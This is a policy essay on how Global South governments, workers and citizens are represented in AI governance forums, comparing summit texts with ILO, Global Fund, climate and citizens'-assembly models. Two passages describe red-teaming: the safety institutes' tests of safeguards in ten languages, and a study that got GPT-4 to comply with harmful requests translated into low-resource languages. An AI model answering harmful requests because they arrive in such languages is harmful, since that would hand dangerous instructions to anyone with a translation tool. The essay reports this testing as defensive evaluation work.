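| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 43% | Main theme | Brief | No | No | Only as a field AI can help | Brief |
| African Union strategy, 2024 | Nearly all | No heading | Covered | No heading | No heading | Main theme | Covered |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 29% | No | Main theme | Brief | No | Main theme | Main theme |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 47% | No | Main theme, as reskilling | Mostly in companies' separate promises | No | Main theme, as efficiency | Main theme |
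| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Not counted | Main theme | Covered | No heading | No heading | No heading | No heading |
| UN panel's preliminary report, 2026 | 48% of members, by nationality | Covered | Covered | No heading | No heading | Covered | Main theme |

Bletchley and New Delhi, taken alone, would seem to confirm the hypothesis. The British summit warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Indian summit, which had more Southern endorsers, produced a text about sharing AI's benefits, training workers and saving energy.

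The Paris statement does not fit this explanation. It had the smallest share of Southern signatories of the three, yet it dropped catastrophic risk and took up labour, the environment and access a year before the summit moved to a Southern country. France wanted its summit to attract investment and promote AI in the public interest. The choice of host probably explains more of the change than who attended.

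American policy changed in the same period. The Biden administration supported the Bletchley agenda, while the Trump administration has been suspicious of international talk of AI safety and has put adoption first. By the New Delhi summit, a host that wanted the United States to endorse its declaration had a strong reason to describe the dangers vaguely. According to Tanner and colleagues, a White House adviser spoke to the Geneva Dialogue about adoption and economic growth. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach. Governments outside the Global South therefore also want to talk about AI's benefits.

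The International AI Safety Report also shows that the list of risks can change while governments nominate advisers in the same way. The January 2025 edition had sections on the environment, privacy and the gap in AI research between countries. The 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Among risks to society at large, it kept only effects on jobs and human autonomy. Southern advisers sat on the panel for both editions, but the second had no sections on the subjects of most obvious interest to their countries.

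The UN panel's July 2026 report covers a wider range. Tanner and colleagues list seven areas in it, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. The panel found that about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% in China. It attributed the AI divide to unequal influence over how AI develops as well as unequal access. It also warned that the length of software tasks AI agents can do is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind.

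The General Assembly had asked the panel to assess opportunities, risks and impacts, so even an all-European panel would have had to cover most of these subjects. The panel's members may well have pushed for this breadth too, since nearly half of them are nationals of Group of 77 countries. The two reports also overlap on biological threats, cyberattacks, jobs and human autonomy, perhaps partly because Bengio has a leading role in both.

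### What African governments chose by themselves

The African Union's strategy comes closest to a text written without Northern governments. None of its four groups of risk, from environmental harm to threats to African values, is about weapons or loss of human control. The environmental group covers electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres that could threaten water supplies, as Okolo and Raji describe. The structural group includes unemployment, intellectual property and unequal access to AI.

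The African categories sort risks by where they come from, whereas the European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by how dangerous they are. Regulators can use a severity scale to decide where to start, and a very unlikely but enormous disaster can go at the top of it. The African categories help officials notice harms that a European scale might miss, such as the loss of indigenous knowledge, but don't help them choose whether to address a polluted river or a biased loan decision first.

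This is the best evidence in the table that composition matters, because the emphasis on pollution and African values follows from who wrote the text. However, the strategy was meant to promote development with AI, so catastrophes were less relevant to it than to a safety summit. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda have also engaged with catastrophic risks elsewhere, endorsing the Bletchley warning and agreeing in Seoul to work on thresholds for severe risks.

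### Tests in ten languages

The best case for an effect on research comes from the network of safety institutes. In a joint exercise coordinated by Singapore's institute, its members tested how well safeguards work in languages other than English. The results, published in June 2025, covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

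They gave the models more than 6,000 prompts translated from English. Some were requests for help with violent or non-violent crime, for private information or for protected intellectual property. Others were "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human speakers of the language checked its judgements.

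Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, especially against jailbreaks, though the gap varied by language and kind of harm. How often the automatic judge disagreed with human reviewers also varied, which is a problem for testing hundreds of languages at low cost. A model with weak safeguards in Swahili could still get a reassuring score if the judge is also poor at Swahili.

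Membership seems to have influenced which languages were tested. Swahili was the only African language, and Kenya is the only African member. Singapore had its own reasons to lead, since it has four official languages and had already organised a competition to find biased answers in Asian languages. But Farsi and Telugu were also tested, although neither Iran nor India belongs to the network. Testers can therefore include a language even if its home country isn't a member, provided they can find people who speak it.

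Because the exercise used translated prompts, Kenyan testers could find out whether a model's safeguards against familiar dangers worked in Swahili, but not whether Swahili speakers face dangers that nobody had written down in English. Broader membership added languages to the tests but no new harms, and adding more members would not automatically change that. There is no public evidence that a developer changed a model because of the results.

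### What the public fears

Surveys give some idea of whether governments or civil society groups are closer to public opinion. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries about AI in spring 2025. About half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about its growing use, roughly the same share as in the United States and Italy. In India, 89% were confident that their country would regulate AI well. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI.

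The UN Development Programme surveyed people in 21 countries for its 2025 *Human Development Report* and found much optimism about AI. In countries with low or medium development, 70% of respondents expected AI to make them more productive. Across all the countries, only 13% feared it would lead to job losses, even though half thought a machine could do their current job.

These answers are closer to the governments' emphasis on access than to the coalitions' warnings. A minister in Geneva who asks for computing power is probably asking for something most people at home would welcome. The Indian figure is awkward for civil society groups that warn about state surveillance, although the people who trust their government may not be the ones it watches.

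Optimism about a little-known technology is also a weak guide to what people would want after learning more about it. Pew asked whether people were concerned but not about what, so its results can't show whether Kenyans would worry more about job losses or an engineered pandemic. Consultations by organisations don't supply this information either. For example, Globethics (2026) based its Latin American and Caribbean position on a regional survey, a webinar and a meeting during a ministerial summit. These reached organisations active in the region but not a sample of its people.

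### Does catastrophic risk crowd out present harm?

Many Southern organisations think that attention to future catastrophes displaces attention to harms people already suffer. The Global South Alliance wants rules based on "lived realities", such as labour exploitation, unequal schooling and unsafe products, rather than mainly on "hypothetical future risks". The present harms are certain and have identifiable victims, while scientists still disagree about the chance of losing control of AI. Most experts on catastrophic risk also work in a few rich countries, so a forum that concentrates on that risk will tend to treat those countries' experts as the authorities.

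The summit declarations allow a rough test of whether concern about catastrophic risk kept other dangers off the agenda. If it did, those dangers should have become more prominent in the Paris and New Delhi declarations, which no longer mentioned catastrophic risk. Neither mentioned surveillance. Labour did appear, though mostly as a question of skills and the future of work, not of what companies pay data labellers in Nairobi. The texts dealt mainly with access and economic growth. At least in these texts, the promise of development and governments' reluctance to criticise themselves seem to have done more than catastrophic risk to keep out the harms that civil society groups care about most.

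Experiments on individuals support the same conclusion. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain different headlines about AI. Those who read that AI might destroy humanity became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. It is weaker evidence about summits, where programme time is fixed, and nobody has repeated the experiment with, for example, Nigerian officials.

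Time is scarce, as the Group of 77 had warned on behalf of its small delegations. In Geneva, two thematic discussions sometimes ran at the same time, and a country with one AI specialist had to choose between them. That specialist might reasonably go to the session on funding. Some civil society groups could hardly take part. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at a meeting after the Dialogue described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue".

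Safety work and other needs compete less directly for money. A foundation set up to reduce catastrophic risk probably wouldn't fund rural internet access if it stopped funding AI safety. Canada's aid budget and Britain's testing institute are also funded separately. The competition is stronger for staff time inside a Southern ministry or institute, where a handful of people do all the work. A Kenyan engineer who spends a month on tests for the network can't spend that month checking an algorithm that decides who gets welfare payments.

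Some of the work serves both purposes, however. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of them. The model refused almost all of the same requests in English. Later models are likely to be better protected, but the experiment shows that poor performance in Zulu was a problem for everyone, since anyone with a translation tool could exploit it to get dangerous instructions. The regional testing facilities the Global South Alliance wants could check for this weakness as well as for mistakes in a health chatbot. They would be less useful for testing whether a model can help design a pathogen, because those tests require specialist biologists and a good deal of secrecy.

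### What the South stands to lose

A global catastrophe would by definition reach the South, and poor countries would often be least able to cope with it. By the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters in rich countries. If AI helped someone start another pandemic, poor countries would have little reason to expect fairer treatment. Southern governments that discuss only development leave decisions about this danger to countries that are better protected against it.

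This argument shows that Southern populations have a stake in the subject, but not that their delegates should put it first. Weak health systems make every natural outbreak more dangerous, as well as an AI-assisted pandemic, so a minister could reply that clinics and vaccine factories are a better use of her effort. Her choice depends partly on how likely she thinks the catastrophe is and on whether anything she says could make it less likely.

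Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, focus on the second question. They think it plausible that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe and argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could have more influence over it than experts assume. They give three technical reasons: developers might train powerful models on computers in these countries, much of the human feedback that shapes models comes from workers there, and people anywhere can adapt models whose weights are public. They also argue that these countries could have political influence, because coalitions of Southern countries have often shaped international rules.

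The article's reasons do not all hold equally well today. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme when the article appeared, but if the UN panel's figures are right, all countries outside the United States and China together have only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI systems. Most Southern countries therefore have little control over where companies train models. Human feedback gives them less leverage than it did, because developers now also train models using feedback from other models and tasks with answers that a computer can check. Public weights have become more important as open models have improved, though they also make it easier to avoid any single country's laws on misuse.

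Southern countries may have more leverage over hardware. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama were among ten partners that joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, in June 2026. The United States plans to pilot a system for tracking shipments of chips and minerals with Panama's ports and customs. So far these governments have used their leverage for trade and investment. None is known to have made its cooperation conditional on safety tests or on being told about serious accidents.

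Abungu and colleagues' political argument has held up best. They use two precedents to show how much it can matter how Southern governments frame a problem. In climate talks, many argued that a fast move away from fossil fuels would hold back their growth. In disputes over patents, they argued that public health should come before intellectual property, and in 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that countries could override drug patents to protect public health. Abungu and colleagues then consider what would happen if Southern countries decided that highly capable AI was crucial to their development. In its 2026 speeches, the Group of 77 came fairly close to that position.

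A development argument doesn't have to weaken safety rules. The patent campaign succeeded because it tied a demand on rich countries to AIDS, a danger that poor people already faced. Costa Rica's request for incident reporting could work similarly, because countries that use a model need warning of serious faults, whether a mistranslated symptom or a loss of control.

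## Ways of tying representatives to the people they speak for

A data labeller in Nairobi has a direct interest in what AI forums discuss, but no regular way to choose, instruct or dismiss a delegate. Factory workers, people with HIV and Indigenous peoples were once in much the same position at international meetings on labour, health and climate. The organisations that ran those meetings gave them places under written rules, and some of those rules are old enough that their weaknesses are well known.

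### Unions and employers at the ILO

The International Labour Organization (ILO) has set international labour standards since 1919. Each member state sends four delegates to its yearly conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) lets the government nominate all four, but it must choose the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with the country's "most representative" employers' and workers' organisations, where these exist. Delegates vote individually, so a Kenyan trade unionist can vote against the Kenyan government. A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes and binds only the countries that ratify it.

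The separate vote matters when a government and its workers disagree. In 2025 India's government opposed a binding convention on digital platform work, according to *Multi Polarity Underpins the ILC Meeting* (Umesh, 2025), an article in an Indian communist party's weekly. India's workers' delegate was free to vote the other way. The conference adopted the convention in June 2026, the global union federation IndustriALL reported. Many data labellers find work through such platforms, so the ILO has probably already written rules for part of the AI industry, and workers' delegates had a vote on them. None of the AI forums gives workers a similar vote.

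Each government pays the travel costs of its whole delegation, including the trade unionists. A credentials committee of one government, one employers' and one workers' delegate hears complaints about how a government chose its delegation or travel costs it failed to pay. The conference can then, by a two-thirds vote, refuse to admit a delegate. If a government names no workers' delegate, the employers' delegate from that country may speak but not vote, which gives employers a reason to care whether workers are present.

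These safeguards did not help Malaysian workers in 2025. The Malaysian Trades Union Congress complained that the official delegation had 40 government officials, eight employers' representatives and nobody from the congress, according to Newswav's *MTUC claims it was excluded from ILC Conference, former sec-gen clarifies*. The labour ministry replied that a court had ordered the congress to elect new leaders, that the election had been delayed until August, and that the committee running it had no mandate to nominate anyone (The Sun's *No worker representation in ILC due to MTUC not having official leadership*). Even if the ministry was right, a dispute inside one organisation left the country's workers without a representative in Geneva.

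A government can also interfere with the choice. Umesh reports that the 2025 conference found India in breach of the rule because it had shut out one union federation and refused a woman adviser nominated by another. His party is close to the second federation, so this is a partisan account. He says the conference only advised India to comply in future. Belarus is a worse case. The EU's 2026 statement, EEAS's *ILC114*, describes the official union federation as strongly dependent on the authorities. The president of the country's independent union congress had spent three and a half years in prison. A state that controls the largest union can follow the rule and still choose the workers' representative who is supposed to challenge it.

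### Patients on the board of the Global Fund

The Global Fund, which opened in 2002, pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Its board has twenty votes, split into two groups of ten. Donor governments, companies and private foundations hold the votes in one group. In the other, developing-country governments hold seven votes, while NGOs from developing countries, NGOs from rich countries, and people living with or affected by the three diseases hold one each.

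If the board can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority in each group. Four members of the second group can therefore block a decision that every donor supports. The three non-governmental members need only one government to join them to do so. This is the strongest position affected people hold in any of the four models, although the communities' seat originally carried no vote.

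Each constituency decides how to choose and replace its board member, and the fund helps poorer constituencies pay to prepare for and attend meetings. The communities' delegation chooses from people who apply through open calls. This keeps health ministries out of the choice, but it makes the member answerable to a circle of experienced activists, while a woman with tuberculosis in rural Malawi has no vote on who is chosen.

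In November 2011 the board cancelled a whole round of grants because donors had not provided enough money. The communities had a vote by then, but while a vote can stop a bad decision, it cannot raise money. Similarly, a Southern veto over an AI summit declaration might remove an unwelcome sentence, but it would not make anyone pay for a computing centre in Lusaka.

### Observers at the climate talks

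The UN climate secretariat recognises nine constituencies of observers: business, environmental groups, farmers, Indigenous peoples, local governments, researchers, trade unions, women's groups and youth. Organisations apply, and governments admit them unless at least a third of the states present object. Each constituency picks its own contact people, who share out scarce passes and find speakers. Observers cannot vote, and the chair of a meeting decides whether there is time to hear them.

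A trust fund of voluntary contributions pays for government delegates from poorer countries to attend, which helps small ministries send someone, but most observers have to raise their own money. An equivalent fund for AI would ease the Group of 77's staffing problem but would not help a union of content moderators.

Observers attend by permission, which organisers can withdraw. At the UN climate conference in Madrid in December 2019, UN security staff removed about 200 people after a protest and kept other observers out for the rest of the day. Civil society was similarly excluded from the leaders' day in New Delhi, but unlike the climate observers, it had no recognised constituencies that could negotiate its return.

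Indigenous peoples have gained more formal representation than the other observers at the climate talks. Under a 2018 decision, they hold seven of the fourteen seats on the working group that guides the talks' platform for Indigenous and local knowledge. Indigenous organisations choose these seven members, one for each of seven world regions, and governments fill the other seats. The group promotes exchanges of knowledge and has no say over emissions targets, so governments risked little by agreeing to equal representation.

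### Assemblies chosen by lot

Organisers of a citizens' assembly draw ordinary people by lot, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and education. The members hear from experts, discuss the subject for days or weeks, and write recommendations. Whoever commissions the assembly normally pays the members. Random selection makes it hard for a ministry or company to fill the assembly with its supporters. This is a very pure form of what Pitkin calls descriptive representation. Nobody authorised the members, and the public can't remove them.

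France's Citizens' Convention on Climate brought together 150 people in 2019. President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. When the members met again in early 2021, they gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. If they had been elected, they could have campaigned against him at the next election as a body representing voters.

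Representatives can be chosen by a worldwide lottery. Davies reports in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the Global Citizens' Assembly chose 100 people by lot for an assembly linked to the 2025 climate conference in Brazil, and that participants spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject. If such a lottery followed population, about 80 of 100 places would go to people in Group of 77 countries, nearly twice that group's share of seats at Bletchley. But with only 100 places, each country's representation depends heavily on chance. Indonesia could expect three or four members, while Kenya, with about 0.7% of the world's people, would have a roughly even chance of getting none.

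The table applies the four tests to all four models. For the last test, it lists the evidence outsiders can use to judge whose interests a member serves.

| Model | Who chooses? | Who can remove? | Who pays? | Evidence of interests served | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO workers' delegate | Government, in agreement with unions | Conference, by refusing credentials | Own government | Individual votes | One vote in four per country |
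| Global Fund communities' member | The communities' delegation | The same delegation | Largely the fund | Positions taken on the board | One vote in twenty, and a share in a veto |
| Climate observer | Own organisation, after admission by states | Own organisation; the UN can withdraw a pass | Mostly own organisation | Public statements | May speak if there is time |
| Assembly member | A lottery | Nobody outside the assembly | Whoever commissions it | Published recommendations | Advice |

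### A delegate for data workers

The ILO model would suit a summit or the UN Dialogue better than the UN scientific panel, whose members are meant to follow the evidence, not instructions. If the hosts of the next summit reserved a place for data workers from each of several countries, with the right to speak in plenary and comment on drafts, someone would have to choose who filled Kenya's place.

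Under the ILO rule, the labour ministry would probably turn to the Central Organization of Trade Unions, the country's main federation. Its secretary-general, Francis Atwoli, is well established in Geneva, where he won re-election at the ILO in 2024 with 97 of 130 votes, according to The Standard's *Atwoli re-elected member of International Labour Organisation (ILO) for the fifth time*. But those votes came from the conference, not from people who label images in Nairobi. Most of the federation's members work in other trades and may have different worries about AI. A tea picker might fear a harvesting machine, while a labeller might want counselling after a day of watching violent videos.

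So the rule would have to refer to the trade. The ministry would need the agreement of organisations that data workers have formed themselves, such as the African Content Moderators Union and Kenya's Data Labelers Association, and the federation could lend staff and advice. The ILO has a precedent for including people whom ordinary unions often miss. The Self-Employed Women's Association, an Indian organisation of women in informal work, took part in the 2025 conference through India's delegation. It sat in the group that drafted a text on informality and says it got key points added (SEWA (2025)). Other Indian unions complained about this same delegation, so a government's freedom to choose delegates can let in neglected workers as well as keep out critics.

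Indonesia has several rival union confederations, so the ministry there would have to decide which of them counted. The Permanent Court of International Justice dealt with a similar question in its first advisory opinion, in 1922, on a Dutch workers' delegate. The Dutch government had agreed on a name with three smaller federations, which together had more members than the largest one, and the largest objected. The court found the nomination lawful, reasoning that a government should seek agreement among all the most representative organisations but that no single one has a veto. For Indonesia, this would mean asking the confederations to agree on a data worker and, if they failed, accepting the name with the widest support among organisations that have such workers as members.

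The hosts would publish the delegates' names two months ahead. Any organisation of data workers in the delegate's country should be able to challenge the choice, even if it is unregistered, since a hostile government can refuse to register it. A committee of three people from other countries, one each from a government, an AI company and a union, would hear objections and could refuse the delegate or divide the speaking time. The committee would need to decide quickly and would sometimes be wrong.

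The ILO's penalty for a missing delegate is harder to copy. It works because employers want to keep their vote, and delegates at summits don't vote. Hosts could instead refuse a speaking slot to companies that buy data work from a country until that country's workers had a delegate. The companies would then have a reason to press the ministry to send one, though a chief executive with private access to the host might not mind losing the slot.

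National seats also suit this workforce badly, because many moderators in Nairobi came from other African countries when companies needed speakers of their languages. A Kenyan delegate might not speak for an Ethiopian on a work permit. A single African seat would represent them better, with the workers' organisations choosing the delegate and the African Union paying the expenses. For the scientific panel, it would be enough to let such delegates submit evidence and require the panel to publish a response. The experts would keep control of the text, and workers would at least learn why the panel had left something out.

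### A citizens' track and other proposals

In March 2026 the Swiss foreign ministry's democracy section joined Connected by Data and the ISWE Foundation, which promotes public participation, in holding an online workshop on a "citizens' track" for more than fifty people. Davies, writing for the project, then proposed the track to the UN Dialogue. Under the proposal, assemblies around the world would discuss questions that the Dialogue had identified and report to the 2027 session. In later years a permanent global assembly could influence the agenda at set points, and someone would track what happened to its advice.

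Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) reports doubts among the workshop's own participants. Some objected that "citizen" excludes migrants and refugees. Others distrusted the UN as a partner, or thought that without careful design only people with spare time, money and an existing interest would take part. They also wanted to involve communities near data centres in the Global South, which a purely random draw would rarely include because few people live beside one.

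The best evidence for the proposal comes from a national exercise. Davies describes classroom discussions for Britain's education department in 2025 that reached more than 1,000 students in six weeks and led to changes in government standards for AI in schools. Connected by Data worked on that project and has an interest in presenting it well. The exercise also advised a single ministry that had asked the question and could act on the answer, whereas at the Dialogue 193 governments would receive the advice and none would have to reply. The United Nations' published account of its 2027 plans does not mention a citizens' track.

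Regional consultations are more firmly established. The United Nations held them before the Geneva session, and the five civil society coalitions that reviewed it want the practice to continue. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) also recommends them, along with hybrid meetings and explicit targets for balance. A meeting in Nairobi or Bogotá saves participants a visa and most of the fare. The Global Network Initiative proposes attaching consultations to existing events, such as the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa. This is cheap and sensible, though it would mostly reach the digital rights groups that attend them. Organisers also have to show what they did with the results. The Global South Alliance also wants a civil society liaison officer and a chance to review final documents before publication.

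The UN has also tried travel support. Its joint secretariat chose participants from developing countries after a worldwide call, and four bodies provided money or help in kind: the ASEAN Foundation, Slovakia's foreign ministry and two German political foundations, Friedrich Ebert and Heinrich Böll. The UN General Assembly had required such contributions to be public, so recipients can find out who the donors were, which is usually not possible with pooled sponsorship, but the UN's list gives no amounts. The scheme widened attendance, but because officials chose the travellers, people at home had no say in who went. Constituencies could nominate the travellers instead, much as climate observers divide up their passes.

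Requiring representatives to disclose their funders would be even easier. Since 2023, people registering for UN climate conferences have had to state their affiliation, which helped campaigners count the fossil fuel lobbyists. A similar rule on funding at AI summits would let a journalist see, for example, that Google had paid for a speaker's work. Disclosure would help outsiders ask representatives better questions, but the people they speak for would still need some way to act on the answers.

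A permanent secretariat would carry records and knowledge from one summit to the next. The Global Network Initiative wants clear rules on how governments choose hosts and set agendas, and regular checks on past promises. A small office could do much of this by keeping drafts, publishing dates years ahead and running the credentials procedure described above. The ILO's staff may not take instructions from any government, and an AI secretariat would need the same protection. If the United States, a Gulf state or a few companies provided most of its funding, participants would have reason to doubt its independence. Hosts are unlikely to welcome a secretariat, because controlling the programme is a large part of what they get in return for paying for a summit.

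Countries can hold their representatives to account in some ways without a new international body. After the 2025 ILO conference, a delegation led by the chair of Kenya's parliamentary labour committee submitted a report to the House for adoption, according to a document from the Parliament of Kenya. Kenya's ministers could do the same after a meeting of the network of safety institutes. Members of parliament could then ask what Kenya had proposed and whether others had taken it into account.

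### Who will run the 2027 Dialogue

On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea to co-chair the New York session. Williams, her country's UN ambassador, had already co-chaired a working group on reforming the General Assembly, according to the government information service SKNIS. Saint Kitts and Nevis has fewer than 50,000 people. South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026).

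The co-chairs have influence because they write the summary and choose the main topics. Before the Geneva session, almost 200 people and organisations sent the previous co-chairs 366 expressions of interest in leading the thematic discussions (United Nations (2026)), for a handful of places. A co-chair from a very small mission may also be quicker to notice that parallel sessions exclude states with only one diplomat available.

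Williams nevertheless has no mandate from the rest of the South. The Assembly's president chose her, other developing countries can't recall her, and a co-chair who openly took their side would soon lose everyone else's trust. Her nationality makes the agenda more likely to include small states' concerns, but it probably does little else.

The co-chairs must hold consultations among governments before the Compact's review in September 2027. The first co-chairs found that views still differed on the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Negotiating an agreement gives Southern governments more than the chance to make a speech, but it also gives the United States and China a chance to block what they dislike. Civil society can only contribute from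 outside the consultations, and its coalitions have asked the co-chairs to meet them at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting that falls about midway between the two Dialogues.

At the September review, the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue, so a reform that needs several years to show results might not have that long.

### The price of a stronger tie

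Elections, credentials and consultations take time. The ILO normally discusses a convention at two successive yearly conferences, as it did with platform work. If the tasks that AI agents can complete keep doubling in length every four to seven months, they will be about three to eight times as long by the second discussion. Rules on data workers' pay can wait for unions in forty countries to agree on a delegate, because the problem will still be there next year, but a warning about a dangerous model can't wait that long.

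Representative bodies also tend to know less about the technology. A person drawn by lot may know what it is like to lose welfare payments because of a faulty algorithm but have nothing useful to add on how to measure a model's ability to design a pathogen. Training narrows the gap, but the organisers choose the trainers and so can influence what delegates learn. Specialists could take charge of test methods while delegates help decide how much risk is acceptable, the same division of work that would suit small and wide forums.

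The most serious danger for people under repressive governments is that the government will control their representatives, as in Belarus. Letting each constituency choose its own representatives, as the Global Fund does, is safer there, although it favours groups that are already organised. Lotteries avoid both problems if members can speak freely when they return home. Since no single method is safe everywhere, a forum could reasonably use an ILO-style rule for countries with independent unions and a regional constituency for those without.

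Governments and companies may also accept all of this because the people who hold the seats decide so little. A data worker who spends months winning a contested nomination, then gets three minutes at the end of a plenary, has given the forum legitimacy and received very little in return. Organisations with few staff should ask what they could change by holding a seat before they compete for it. For data workers in 2027, campaigning for Kenya to ratify the platform convention might well be a better use of those months.
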